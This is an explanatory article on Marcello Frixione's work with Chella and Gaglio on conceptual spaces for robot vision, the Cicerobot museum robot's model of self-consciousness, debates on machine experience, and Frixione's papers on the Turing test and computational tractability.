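# Marcello Frixione on artificial consciousness and conceptual spaces

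## Who is Marcello Frixione, and how does a conceptual space connect a robot's camera to its words?

Marcello Frixione is an Italian philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Genoa. Much of his work is about what concepts are, how people store them, and how a computer might. In the 1990s, he and two engineers at the University of Palermo, Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio, designed a robot vision system based on the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that thinking relies on conceptual spaces. These are geometric spaces whose axes are qualities such as size, colour or pitch, and in which things that are more similar lie closer together. The three later extended the design to moving scenes, and then to a museum-guide robot with a model of self-consciousness. Frixione has also written alone on the Turing test and on the computational limits of models of the mind. He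 and Antonio Lieto, a researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive science, have examined how machines should represent concepts. With Chella, they proposed conceptual spaces as a common format for computer models of the mind.

According to his *Curriculum vitae* of July 2021, Marcello Frixione has a philosophy degree (1986) and a doctorate in the philosophy of science (1993), both from Genoa, but the post he took up at the University of Salerno in 1997 was in computer science. He became associate professor of the philosophy and theory of language there in 2002 and full professor in 2007. He moved to the University of Genoa in 2011 and directed its department of antiquity, philosophy and history from 2018 to 2021. The university lists him as the teacher of its philosophy of mind course for 2026/27, with lessons from February 2027.

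### What ties a symbol to a thing

Suppose a robot's program contains the sentence "Hammer#1 is on the table". The programmer knows which hammer that is, but in the program "Hammer#1" is only a string of characters. Rules connect it to other strings, but not to the object in front of the camera. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this as the symbol grounding problem. Chella, in *Grounding Ontologies in the External World*, argues that it is crucial above all for autonomous robots, which have to find the meaning of their symbols in their own internal structures. Gaglio (1995), in *Performance Aspects In A Complex Cognitive Architecture For Artificial Vision*, approached the problem through logic. Logicians give a symbol its meaning by assigning it an item in an abstract model, which is enough to check whether an argument is valid. A robot that has to pick up the hammer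 needs something more concrete, which it can build from its own measurements.

*A cognitive architecture for artificial vision* (Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, 1997) adds a level of representation between the sensor data and the sentences. The architecture has three areas. The subconceptual area extracts edges, contours and textures from the camera data and fits simple solids to them, without yet sorting anything into kinds. The linguistic area holds sentences in a logical language, which might define a hammer as a thing with a handle and a head. The conceptual area, between the two, is a conceptual space in which each solid in the scene is a point. The symbols of the linguistic area refer to these points, and the sensor processing connects the points to the physical objects.

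Pixels alone would make a poor meaning for a word, because nearly every pixel changes when a lamp moves or the robot steps to the left, even if the word refers to a hammer that has stayed the same. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2001), in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*, therefore require that the middle level at least not depend on the lighting or the point of view. Symbols have a different weakness. Two symbols are either the same or not, so a knowledge base that contains only "box" and "cylinder" cannot record that an object is a box with slightly rounded edges. In a geometric space, that object is a point close to the other boxes.

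The three areas work in parallel, and information passes between them in both directions. Chella describes the conceptual space as a workspace that low-level and high-level processes share. Some computations go only from the sensors to the sentences, while in others a sentence guides what the robot looks for next, as in the hammer example below.

### A shape as eleven numbers

The Palermo papers call a point in the conceptual space a knoxel, by analogy with "pixel". A knoxel is the smallest item at the chosen level of analysis. In the vision system, it is one simple three-dimensional shape together with its position.

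The shapes are superquadrics, a family of solids that computer graphics had already used for years. Three axis lengths A, B and C and two exponents ε₁ and ε₂ fix each one. Its surface consists of all the points

```
x = A · (cos η)^ε₁ · (cos ω)^ε₂
y = B · (cos η)^ε₁ · (sin ω)^ε₂
z = C · (sin η)^ε₁
```

where η runs from −90° to 90° and ω from −180° to 180°, much like latitude and longitude on a globe. (Negative sines and cosines keep their sign when one raises them to a power.) The exponent ε₁ controls the profile of the solid from the side, and ε₂ its outline from above. Exponents well below 1 give square forms, exponents near 1 round ones, and larger exponents pull the surface into points.

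With all five numbers at 1, the formula describes a ball of radius 1. When both exponents are lowered to 0.2, it describes a box with slightly soft edges. At the surface point where η = 0° and ω = 45°, this change raises x and y from 0.71 to 0.93, moving the surface almost to the corner at (1, 1). Exponents of 0.6 give a shape halfway between. The architecture depends on this smooth change because it gives "between a ball and a box" an exact meaning.

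The five shape numbers do not say where the solid is. Three coordinates for its centre and three angles for its orientation bring the total to eleven:

```
k = (A, B, C, ε₁, ε₂, px, py, pz, φ, θ, ψ)
```

Chella and colleagues first take the ordinary straight-line distance between two such vectors as the measure of how unlike two solids are. They then offer an adjustable version, which measures the shape part and the position part separately (orientation counts as position) and gives each a weight:

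```
d = ws · |shape − shape′| + wd · |position − position′|
```

The ball (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the box (1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) differ only in their exponents, by 0.8 each, so their distance in shape is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. If they share a centre and an orientation, this is also their total distance when ws is 1. If the box is instead 3 units away from the ball, and a second, identical ball is 4 units away from the first, the weights determine which of the two has the smaller total distance from the first ball.

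| Weight on shape (ws) | Weight on position (wd) | Distance to the box, 3 units away | Distance to the second ball, 4 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.11 | 4.00 |

With equal weights, the second ball and the box are almost equally close matches. A low weight on position makes the second ball by far the closer match, which suits a robot identifying what kind of thing it is looking at. A low weight on shape favours the box, which might be more useful when the robot is finding what is within reach.

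### Categories without gaps

So far the space contains individual objects. To ground a general word such as "box", the architecture needs a region. Under Gärdenfors's Criterion P, a natural category corresponds to a convex region of some suitable conceptual space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely inside it. Gärdenfors uses "natural categories" to mean the ones that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied in the 1970s, which children learn first and people prefer to use and recognise fastest.

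Criterion P excludes some categories, such as "rounded solid that is not a ball". A flattened solid with axes (1, 1, 0.5) belongs to this category, and so does an elongated one with axes (1, 1, 1.5). Halfway between them is (1, 1, 1), which is a ball and so falls outside the category. The category is therefore not natural under the criterion in this space, and few people would feel they needed a word for it.

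Chella and colleagues report that in practical cases a single-layer perceptron could tell apart the knoxels of boxes, cylinders and spheres. A single-layer perceptron, about the simplest neural network there is, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold, so it can divide a space only along a flat boundary. The exponents show why that might be enough. A box has exponents of roughly (0.2, 0.2), an upright cylinder (0.2, 1) and a ball (1, 1). Plotted on paper, these points form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other two.

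The authors conclude that the three sets are convex and satisfy Criterion P, which goes slightly further than their finding allows. A flat boundary between two sets of examples shows that one could draw convex regions around them without overlap, but not that every point inside those regions is a good box or a good cylinder. The solids are also not quite like Rosch's natural categories, which are things like chairs and hammers. This system does not represent a chair as a single point.

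The perceptron result comes from a 1992 article by Ardizzone, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio. The 2001 paper describes it in one sentence, without giving an error rate or the number of shapes. In the 1997 paper, Chella and colleagues report results from an experimental implementation of the whole architecture, so it did run as a program. The 2001 paper contains no new trial.

### How the robot finds a hammer

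A hammer is too complex for one superquadric, so the system represents it as a set of two knoxels, one for the handle and one for the head. The system connects them using a focus of attention, which the papers compare to a spot of light moving over the scene. The focus moves through the conceptual space, checking one zone after another for knoxels that the system expects to find there.

Here is how a search might go, with invented measurements in centimetres. The subconceptual area has fitted two solids to the image:

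```
k1 = (1.5, 1.5, 15, 0.2, 1,     0, 0, 0,    0, 0, 0)
k2 = (5,   2,   2,  0.2, 0.2,   0, 0, 17,   0, 0, 0)
```

The focus moves first to k1. Its exponents place it in the region for cylinders, and its axis lengths make it long and thin. According to the knowledge base in the linguistic area, a hammer has a handle of about this form, so the system hypothesizes that a hammer is present. It then expects a box-like solid of suitable size somewhere near one end of the cylinder. The focus moves to the zone of the conceptual space where such a knoxel would lie and finds k2, a squared block whose centre is 17 centimetres above the centre of the handle. (The cylinder extends 15 centimetres above its own centre and the block extends 2 centimetres below its centre, so they touch.) The system has now found both parts, so it asserts in its logical language that there is a hammer, say Hammer#1. If the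 object has more parts, the search continues until the system has found each expected part.

A long thin cylinder could just as well be the handle of a broom. Chella explains that when objects have similar parts, the system forms several competing hypotheses and accepts the most plausible one.

The expectation in this example is linguistic because it comes from an explicit description in the knowledge base. Linguistic expectations help the system put an object together from its parts. The focus of attention also follows associative expectations, which link whole objects and are learned from what the system has seen. If hammers have often appeared in the same scene as boxes, the system will look for a box nearby when it finds a hammer, even though no sentence in the knowledge base connects the two.

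One neural network, a variant of the Hopfield network, carries out both. A Hopfield network stores patterns and, given a partial or noisy input, settles into the closest stored pattern. An ordinary one then stays there, but the 1997 design adds delayed connections that push the network from the settled pattern towards the next. In this way, "handle" leads to "head" and "hammer" leads to "box". Chella and colleagues compare the focus to a free-flying robot that navigates the conceptual space and has to visit the expected knoxels.

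The papers differ slightly in how they define the general concept of a hammer in this space. The 2001 paper describes it as a pair of sets, one of possible handles and one of possible heads. Taken literally, that would include a handle in one corner of the room together with a head in another. Chella's later account makes it a set of pairs, each containing the handle and head of one hammer, and requires the head to be in an appropriate spatial arrangement. The later version is better, because a hammer is more than a list of parts. But the convexity requirement doesn't cover it, because Criterion P, as the papers state it, applies to sets of single knoxels, not to sets of pairs. The papers show how the robot can find a hammer, but not that "hammer" is a natural category in Gärdenfors's sense.

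### Three other ways to describe an object

Several of these ingredients were already common in computer vision, and the 2001 paper compares its approach with three established ones. The closest mathematically is the feature space, long a standard tool for classifying images, which also represents an object as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with a measure of distance. The paper acknowledges the similarity but says the two approaches differ in purpose. Engineers usually choose features that stay close to the image and separate one class from another, while the Palermo group chose its axes so that a rich description in words could follow from them. A feature space also normally treats an object as a whole, so it represents a hammer as a single point, without representing the handle separately.

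Recognition by components, which the psychologist Irving Biederman developed in the 1980s, describes an object as a few simple solids plus a graph of the relations between them, such as "on top of" or "at the end of". Chella and colleagues say that their system is a particular kind of recognition by components. It doesn't need the graph because the relations are already implicit in the coordinates. For example, subtracting the position of k1 from that of k2 gives (0, 0, 17), which places the head directly above the handle. The conceptual space also supplies a distance between shapes, which traditional component models did not readily offer.

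Shimon Edelman's Chorus of Prototypes, from the 1990s, describes a new object only by its distance from each of a set of stored objects. A donkey might be close to the stored horse, further from the cow and a long way from the teapot. This works well for unfamiliar things, as does the conceptual space. But the distances in the Chorus measure only what an object resembles, whereas a knoxel's numbers give its length, squareness and position, so a symbol can attach to them directly. Like a feature space, the Chorus does not represent an object's parts.

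Frixione and his co-authors conclude from this that conceptual spaces generalise the most common approaches to high-level vision, since theirs has features, parts and a metric at once. This is a fair comparison of formats, but the paper does not compare performance by running the four methods on the same images. The advantage in handling parts also depends on the objects being things like hammers and chairs, because a crumpled shirt or a hedge has no obvious breakdown into a few superquadrics.

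### Which axes, and which distance?

The 2001 paper acknowledges that nobody had a principled way to choose the dimensions of a conceptual space, or a metric that captures the important relations between shapes. The rest of the design depends on these choices, since a category may be convex on one set of axes but not on another, and a poor metric makes the similarity measurements unreliable.

The paper's distance formula shows the difficulty. It combines lengths and exponents under one square root, so the result depends on the unit of length. If lengths are in centimetres, extending a hammer's handle axis from 15 to 16 changes the shape part of the distance by 1, almost as much as turning a ball into a box. In metres, the same extension changes it by 0.01. The formula's two weights cannot correct this because they balance shape against position, not one shape parameter against another.

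Orientation causes a second problem. A box with axes (1, 2, 1) and a box with axes (2, 1, 1) turned 90° about the vertical are the same solid in the same place. Yet with both weights at 1 and angles in radians, their knoxels are about 2.99 apart, more than twice the distance between the ball and the box.

Most current vision systems learn their axes instead of relying on people to choose them. A large neural network learns from many images to turn each one into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that similar images end up close together. This produces a workable set of dimensions that can handle shirts and hedges. But the Palermo group most wanted dimensions whose meaning people could state, and a single learned axis seldom has such a meaning. The group's complaint about the Chorus of Prototypes, that its coordinates do not correspond to features of the object, therefore applies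 to most learned spaces as well.

Chella made a similar case against grounding symbols in neural networks alone. He objected that such networks are opaque, need large numbers of labelled examples, usually have to be retrained from scratch when new examples are added, and do not easily combine concepts. Some of these objections are dated, since large pretrained networks can now learn a new category from a few examples or a description in words, but networks are still criticized as opaque.

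The two approaches can also be combined. Schneider, Krause and colleagues have a user describe an object's characteristics, translate the description into superellipsoids (the same kind of solid as the Palermo boxes and balls), and use the resulting prototypes to train a neural network. The trained network then infers the shape parameters of unknown objects, which the system uses to describe them in ordinary language. The network learns to map sensor data to the space, but people still choose the axes, and the axes keep their meaning. Which metric is right remains an open question, as it was when Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote in 2001.

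## In what sense was the Palermo robot self-conscious?

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio call a robot self-conscious if it can represent and reason about its own perceptions and actions. This is different from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. The original vision system's conceptual space contained only still shapes, so the system could not represent actions. The model of self-consciousness therefore starts with movement.

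### Points that stand for movements

A robot museum guide has to track passing visitors and its own turns. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio use a dynamic conceptual space in *Planning by imagination in Cicerobot, a robot for museum tours*, a paper for a 2005 symposium on machine consciousness. Each knoxel in this space represents a shape together with its simple motion. They assume that people perceive a simple motion as a whole, not as a series of still frames.

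In this space, each of the numbers that describe a solid becomes a function of time. Over a stretch of time T, a constant plus a series of waves, or harmonics, can approximate such a function. For the horizontal position px, this gives

```
px(t) = c0 + a1·cos(2πt/T) + b1·sin(2πt/T)
           + a2·cos(4πt/T) + b2·sin(4πt/T) + ...
```

The coefficients c0, a1, b1 and so on become the new axes, so a group of new axes replaces each old one. With three harmonics, each parameter becomes seven numbers, and the eleven parameters of a solid become 77. If the solid is still, every coefficient except the constants is zero, so the old static space is part of the new one.

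Suppose a sign hangs 100 centimetres to the robot's right. If it is still, c0 is 100 and the other coefficients are zero. If it swings 20 centimetres each way once during T, a1 is 20. If it swings twice, a2 is 20 instead. In the conceptual space, each swinging sign is 20 away from the still one. The two swinging signs are √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3, apart, although they could look identical in a single photograph.

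A sum of waves describes back-and-forth motion better than steady travel in one direction. If the robot drives steadily from 0 to 100 centimetres, the sum of the first three harmonics puts it at about 50 at both the start and the end, because a repeating wave has to end where it began. Adding more harmonics only confines the error to shorter stretches at the two ends. In *Conceptual Spaces and Robotic Emotions*, Chella describes a simpler version that avoids this problem, in which the knoxel of a rolling ball includes its speed and acceleration.

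The authors call a configuration of knoxels a Situation. For example, while the robot drives towards a table, the Situation consists of one knoxel for the still table and another for the moving robot. When the robot turns, its own knoxel jumps to a different point and the table's stays where it was. An Action is a jump of this kind from one Situation to another. It can be the robot's or someone else's, as when a visitor steps aside. Each knoxel has a yes-or-no mark that shows whether the robot perceives what the knoxel represents or only imagines it. The same space can therefore contain the present scene, a goal or a danger to avoid.

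### Rehearsing a route

STRIPS, an influential planning program from 1971, uses logic to check whether an action is possible by looking for sentences that state its preconditions, then adds and deletes sentences to describe its effects. Chella and colleagues replace much of this with geometry. Their robot can check whether a path is free by inspecting the positions of the solids in its conceptual space, and the effect of an action is the Situation expected to follow.

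The system generates a set of expected Situations from the current one, each the result of an action that the geometry allows. It picks one, for instance the one closest to the goal in the conceptual space, moves a simulated robot there and repeats the process. The authors call this simulation imagination.

Always picking the closest Situation could trap a robot behind a wall. If the goal is just beyond the wall and the door is five metres away, moving towards the door takes the robot further from the goal. In the paper's main example, the system therefore starts by drafting a rough symbolic plan from a coarse description of the building. The robot has to get from room B to a marked position in room G, and it simulates carrying out the plan before it moves. On the way to a door, the simulated robot meets the edge of a table, which the plan had not allowed for. The system classifies this as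 the Situation Blocked_path. In its knowledge base, the Action Avoid leads to a Free_path, so it looks for a way round the table and revises the plan. The real robot sets off only when the simulated run is satisfactory.

The authors call planning conscious when linguistic expectations drive it, because the robot then has symbols for the steps of its reasoning, and these symbols refer to knoxels. They call planning unconscious when it relies on learned associations. For example, a robot might learn to turn right when someone points right. Only the result then appears in the conceptual space, without the process that produced it.

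They do not keep to this usage. In the example of the two rooms, the robot "becomes aware" of its symbolic plan only when it simulates the plan in the conceptual space, and they describe the whole procedure as unconscious planning alternating with conscious imagination. So symbolic planning seems to be conscious in one passage and unconscious in another. The second usage fits the rest of their theory better. They follow the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who placed consciousness between raw sensation and thought, and they locate the robot's consciousness in the conceptual area. On either usage, a conscious state is one the system represents in a form its other processes can use, which leaves open whether the robot feels anything.

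### What the museum tests measured

The team used an RWI B21, a wheeled research robot, with stereo cameras, a laser rangefinder and sonar. At their department in Palermo, a user with a hand-held computer asked the robot to find a photo of a particular object and then come to them. On the way, the robot stopped and turned to avoid a person who crossed its path. When other people were standing at its destination, it simulated several attempts to get in and then changed its plan, for example to look for another copy of the object elsewhere. The team also ran the robot in the Telamone hall of the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento in Sicily and reported the same behaviour there. They do not give a success rate or the number of tours, or compare the robot with one that uses a different planner.

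In *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, Chella and Macaluso (2007) date the museum sessions to January–June 2005 and March–July 2006. By the second session, the robot was using its simulation to predict the camera image, and it corrected its estimated position when the actual image differed. Chella and Macaluso compared its path during a tour with that of a robot that relied only on odometry, which estimates position from wheel rotation. The two paths began together, drifted apart, came close again around the turn into a corridor, and then separated again.

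They conclude that their architecture made the robot more precise. But their graph plots the distance between the two paths, not the error of either one. Odometry drifts on any wheeled robot, so correcting it with a camera would help whether or not the robot rehearsed its plans. The comparison is evidence for the image matching, but not for planning by imagination. Chella, Liotta and Macaluso (2007) report in *CiceRobot* that the robot became a fully functional guide and adapted its tours to visitors' preferences. This is a practical success, but it doesn't test self-consciousness either.

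### Perceiving its own perceptions

The simulated robot in the planning example is one body among others. To represent itself as a perceiver, the robot also needs a record of what it perceived. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2008), in *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness*, base self-consciousness on higher-order perception, which is the robot's perception of its own inner world, whereas first-order perception is of the outer world. They introduce second-order points in the conceptual space, each standing for a self-reflective agent, such as the robot itself, a person or another robot that can introspect.

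A year earlier, Chella and Gaglio (2007), in *A Cognitive Approach to Robot Self-Consciousness*, had defined a second-order knoxel as the perception, at time t, of the agent's conceptual space a moment before. The two definitions seem to describe different things, since a past state of a space is not an agent, but they fit together if the robot represents a self-reflective agent by what that agent perceives. A table's knoxel needs only shape, position and motion, while the robot's second-order knoxel also contains a conceptual space, with the table and the robot's own body in it as the robot perceived them a moment ago.

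This reading is an inference from the two definitions. It works better for the robot itself than for other agents, because the robot can copy its own earlier conceptual space. It cannot copy a visitor's, so it would have to work out what the visitor perceives, perhaps from where the visitor is standing and looking.

The step can repeat. Suppose the robot perceives a table straight ahead. A second later, the table is on its left, and a second-order knoxel records that the robot perceived it ahead. After another second, a third-order knoxel can record that the robot had perceived its own earlier perception. Chella and Gaglio connect these knoxels to "meta-predicates" in the linguistic area, which describe the robot perceiving itself and its own actions. They cite the AI pioneer John McCarthy's list of questions that a self-aware machine should be able to answer, including what it is doing now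 and whether it has ever done a certain thing before. In their model, the robot would answer questions close to perception by inspecting its conceptual spaces, and more abstract ones mainly in the linguistic area.

In *A Robot Architecture Based on Higher Order Perception Loop*, Chella reports a working version of an architecture based on higher-order perceptions. More recently, he has approached robot self-awareness through a computational model of inner speech, in which the robot talks to itself, because inner speech helps people develop and maintain self-awareness.

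### How much a robot would have to remember

In the 2005 paper, Chella and colleagues admit two practical limits. The robot has to reconstruct moving scenes in three dimensions in real time, which was then possible only for simple scenes with a few slow objects. It also has to keep the contents of all its conceptual spaces since it began operating. They propose looking for a way for the robot to summarise its past, and still list this as future work in 2008.

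Storage is now the smaller part of the memory problem. A scene of 20 solids, with 77 four-byte numbers for each solid, fills about 6 kilobytes. If the robot records one scene every second, an eight-hour day produces 28,800 scenes, or about 177 megabytes, as long as it stores each scene once and lets the higher-order knoxels refer back to it. A year of these recordings would fit on an ordinary memory card. The harder part is deciding which scenes matter when someone asks the robot why it turned left, and the robot would still need the summaries for that.

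### A self-model without experience?

Someone could accept this whole model and still doubt that the robot experiences anything. A second-order knoxel is a record of an earlier record. Many computer systems keep a log of events and a second log of who has read the first, and few people think this makes them feel anything. Psychological vocabulary can obscure the difference between keeping records and having experiences. In Chella's work on robot emotions, for instance, a response called frustration occurs when people are blocking an exhibit and the robot cannot simulate a way past them. The system then lowers the exhibit's current prominence by shrinking a circle around its knoxel. This may be a useful way to change the robot's priorities, but it gives no reason to think that the robot feels frustrated.

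Chella later co-wrote a general criticism of this kind of theory. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) argue that most theories of robot consciousness replace the problem with an easier one. The theorist picks something that seems less mysterious than consciousness, such as a mechanism for sharing information or a body that interacts with the world, and then redefines "consciousness" to mean little more than having that thing. The theorist does not explain why having it should produce experience.

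Manzotti and Chella name the global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once, but they do not mention the Palermo architecture or conceptual spaces. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio had said in 2005 that their conceptual space works in agreement with that theory, so the criticism also applies to their architecture if they mean it to explain experience. The conceptual space and its second-order knoxels would then be the easier thing, and self-consciousness would be reduced to having records of one's own perceptions.

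Manzotti and Chella accept that a robot built on a mistaken theory might still be conscious, because its physical structure may have properties its designers did not consider. Their criticism therefore does not show that the robot lacks experience. They propose that an experience is identical with the external object. When someone sees a banana, they argue, nothing in the head is yellow and bent, but the banana is, so the experience is the banana. This proposal has a gap much like the one they find in other theories. They object to theories based on the body on the grounds that a washing machine also reacts to its surroundings and processes what it takes in. But a washing machine also interacts with a shirt, and they would need to explain why the shirt is not the machine's experience.

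The simplest reply on behalf of the 2008 model is that its definition of self-consciousness does not mention subjective experience. A robot can meet this definition without feeling anything, so there is no fallacy in building one. Chella and Gaglio did not always stay within this limit when they wrote without Frixione. In their 2009 paper, *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia*, they first say that they use "artificial qualia" somewhat metaphorically, without assuming that the robot truly experiences anything, but later propose that the matching of predicted and actual camera images constitutes the robot's phenomenal experience. Manzotti and Chella criticise this kind of step.

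### Symbols tied to what the robot sees

A more ambitious reply would give a reason why this kind of architecture, and not just any system with records of itself, might support experience. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert offers one in the 2025 conference paper *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*. The "pretty hard" problem is to say which systems have experiences, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers's hard problem is to explain how experience arises at all.

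Schubert imagines Bob, who has become deaf and wears glasses that display a written description of every sound. Bob answers questions, remarks on a noisy motorbike and recognises a favourite song on the radio. He has nearly all the information a hearing person would have, but no experience of sound. Schubert argues that putting the sound processors inside Bob's skull would make no difference. Bob would still lack a connection between the words and the patterns of sound from which the processors derived them. Schubert concludes that experience requires a system to integrate its symbols with the perceptual patterns behind them, moment by moment.

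For vision, this means a constantly updated three-dimensional model of the visible surfaces. Each point of a surface has a colour and a brightness, and similar colours lie close together, much as in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. The system attaches its symbols directly to the model, so each point on a cup is labelled as part of that cup.

Schubert does not discuss the Palermo robot, but it meets part of this condition. Unlike Bob, whose glasses give him only the words, the robot has symbols that refer to knoxels, which form a three-dimensional model that the system builds from sensor data and keeps up to date. But Schubert also requires the model to keep the fine detail of the camera image, so that the system can go back to any part of it and notice something new. A knoxel discards most of this detail. Its eleven numbers can describe the handle of a hammer, but not the scratches on it.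 The later image-matching system does go back to the camera image, but compares mainly long vertical edges.

Schubert also makes a stronger case about what is not enough for experience than about what produces it. Bob's case suggests that symbols alone are not enough, but someone who thinks that experience depends on living nerve tissue could explain the case equally well, because the glasses do not restore the activity that sounds used to cause in Bob's auditory system. Manzotti and Chella could add that integration is one more intermediate level. Schubert concedes part of this, writing that the geometry of a colour space does not explain what colours are like, and that one could not confidently predict feelings even in a robot with the right architecture for them.

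Schubert also separates experience from what he calls objective self-awareness, the ability to describe oneself accurately, as an outside observer might. He grants this to Google's Gemini, a large language model that can describe what it is and what it can do, but he thinks current language models that are not connected to physical perception have no experience at all. The self-consciousness of the 2008 model is closest to objective self-awareness. The main difference is that Gemini's developers trained it to describe itself correctly, whereas the Palermo robot would draw on records of what it had perceived and done.

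## Does Frixione think that machines could be conscious?

Frixione does not appear to have published a view on whether machines could be conscious. The model of robot self-consciousness he proposed with Chella and Gaglio leaves the question open, because a robot could meet its definition without feeling anything. Two papers he wrote alone discuss the related questions of what a conversation with a machine can show about a theory of the mind and how much computation such a theory can reasonably demand. Any view about conscious machines would have to be inferred from his arguments in those papers.

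### Testing a theory by talking to it

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as an imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *The turing test and the interface problem*, Frixione (2015) treats the test as a way to check scientific explanations of the mind against common sense, whereas people usually treat it as a way to find out whether a machine thinks.

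The interface problem is how to relate these explanations to everyday notions about the mind, such as believing, wanting and remembering. Frixione thinks science will probably have to drop many everyday notions because they do not suit its aims and methods. He cites Paul Churchland's case for eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily understand them, do not exist. He also cites Noam Chomsky, who doubts that a science of language has any use for the ordinary idea that words refer to things.

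Suppose that psychologists drop the everyday notion of memory and explain remembering by four separate mechanisms, none of which matches that notion. Their theory might predict reaction times very well, but someone could still ask whether it explains remembering or something else. Frixione suggests building the mechanisms into an artefact and putting it through a form of Turing test, which would "plunge" the explanation back into ordinary experience. If people who talk to the machine find it natural to say that it remembers their names but has forgotten where they work, the four mechanisms together would cover roughly what the everyday notion covers. If people struggle to describe what the machine is doing, the theory may have left something out.

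On this proposal, researchers use the machine to test the theory, so a machine that passed by a method unrelated to the theory would not help them. The philosopher Ned Block, whom Frixione also cites, imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation and looks up its next line. It would pass without containing any account of memory. A large language model works quite differently, but its developers do not build it from a theory of human memory either, so a good conversation with one would not confirm such a theory.

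Frixione claims only that the method could work in principle. It would have limits even with the right kind of machine. Machines built on two theories with different mechanisms could talk equally convincingly, and psychologists would need other evidence to choose between the theories. Judges can also credit a machine with too much. In the 1960s, some people who used ELIZA, a simple program that often turned their statements into questions, felt that it understood them.

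The same method might also test a theory of consciousness, since "feeling" and "being aware" are everyday notions too, and science might replace them. A museum robot with second-order knoxels, its records of what it perceived a moment earlier, could answer visitors' questions about what it had noticed. If visitors found it natural to call the robot aware, these records would match at least part of what people mean by awareness, but the visitors' choice of words would not show that the robot had experiences. Frixione knew of proposals for testing machine consciousness. He cites *Jazz and machine consciousness*, a 2012 paper in which Chella and Manzotti look for a new Turing test, though citing it does not commit him to their view.

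### A time limit for theories of the mind

Block's machine would also need an impossibly large memory. If every message had just ten sensible replies, a table covering every exchange of 20 messages would have about 10²⁰ entries. In *Tractable Competence* (2001), Frixione argues that needing too much time or memory can count against a theory of the mind, as well as against a machine based on it.

A competence theory describes what a mental capacity computes, not how well people perform on a given occasion. A theory of grammar, for instance, covers sentences of any length, even a sentence with 400 clauses that nobody could follow. Researchers had usually treated limits on time and memory as matters of performance, but Frixione argues that some of these limits belong in the competence theory.

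In a passage that Pantsar quotes in *Descriptive complexity, computational tractability, and the logical and cognitive foundations of mathematics* (2020), Frixione writes that a computational theory specifies a function, which must be computable, without assuming anything about the algorithm or its implementation. At first it is hard to see how such a theory could include a time limit, because a faster machine would compute the same function in less time.

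Computer scientists avoid this problem by measuring how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. In *The mind as a complex matter*, a doctoral thesis that builds on Frixione's argument, Zeppi explains that switching from one reasonable type of machine to another changes the difficulty of a problem by at most a polynomial. If one such machine can solve a problem in polynomial time, the others can too. Tractability is therefore a property of the function, so a competence theory can take it into account without describing the brain.

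For an input of size n, a tractable problem might take n³ steps, while an intractable one might take 2ⁿ. *Understanding Time Complexity*, a University of British Columbia course page, reproduces a well-known comparison by the computer scientists Michael Garey and David Johnson, based on a machine that performs a million steps a second.

| Input size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
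| 10 | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 0.008 seconds | 1 second |
| 30 | 0.027 seconds | 17.9 minutes |
| 40 | 0.064 seconds | 12.7 days |
| 50 | 0.125 seconds | 35.7 years |
| 60 | 0.216 seconds | 366 centuries |

Faster hardware helps little. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the exponential task at size 50 in 13 days, but at size 60 it would again need about 37 years. Zeppi argues that human brains are not special enough to escape such limits, since people have only slightly more cortical neurons than whales or elephants. The table supports this conclusion even without the comparison between species, because a brain with a thousand times as many neurons could only handle a task about 10 sizes larger.

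Suppose that, according to a theory, people accept a new belief only after checking that it is consistent with all their other beliefs. If their beliefs are about 50 independent yes-or-no facts, the truth table has 2⁵⁰ rows. Checking a million rows a second would take about 36 years. Either people have a much quicker method, or the theory is wrong.

Nobody knows a method that is quick for every problem of this kind. Computer scientists call the class of tractable yes-or-no problems P. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Consistency checking is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same class, though almost all computer scientists expect them to differ, as Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018) note in *Tractability and the computational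 mind*. If someone proved them equal, the theory of belief above would pass Frixione's test. Some other problems, such as Pantsar's example of finding a perfect strategy for chess on a board of any size, would still fail, because mathematicians have proved that P does not contain every problem solvable in exponential time.

Szymanik and Verbrugge credit Frixione with the P-Cognition Thesis, the claim that human cognitive capacities are limited to functions computable in polynomial time. A psychologist can use the thesis to reject a model before running any experiments.

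### Is polynomial time the right limit?

The thesis would rule out much existing work. Zeppi lists models of Bayesian inference, visual search and reasoning to the best explanation that are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Defenders of these models can reply that people manage these tasks, so the thesis's limit must be wrong.

One reason to doubt the limit is that people mostly deal with small inputs. Szymanik and Verbrugge give the example of a logic student who has to check a formula of 18 symbols. Tractability describes what happens as inputs grow without end, so it does not determine how hard any particular formula is. For small inputs, a tractable method can even be slower than an intractable one. At a million steps a second, an input of size 50 would take about 3,100 years with a tractable method that needs n¹⁰ steps, compared with 36 years with an intractable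 one that needs 2ⁿ. The tractable method becomes faster only from size 59.

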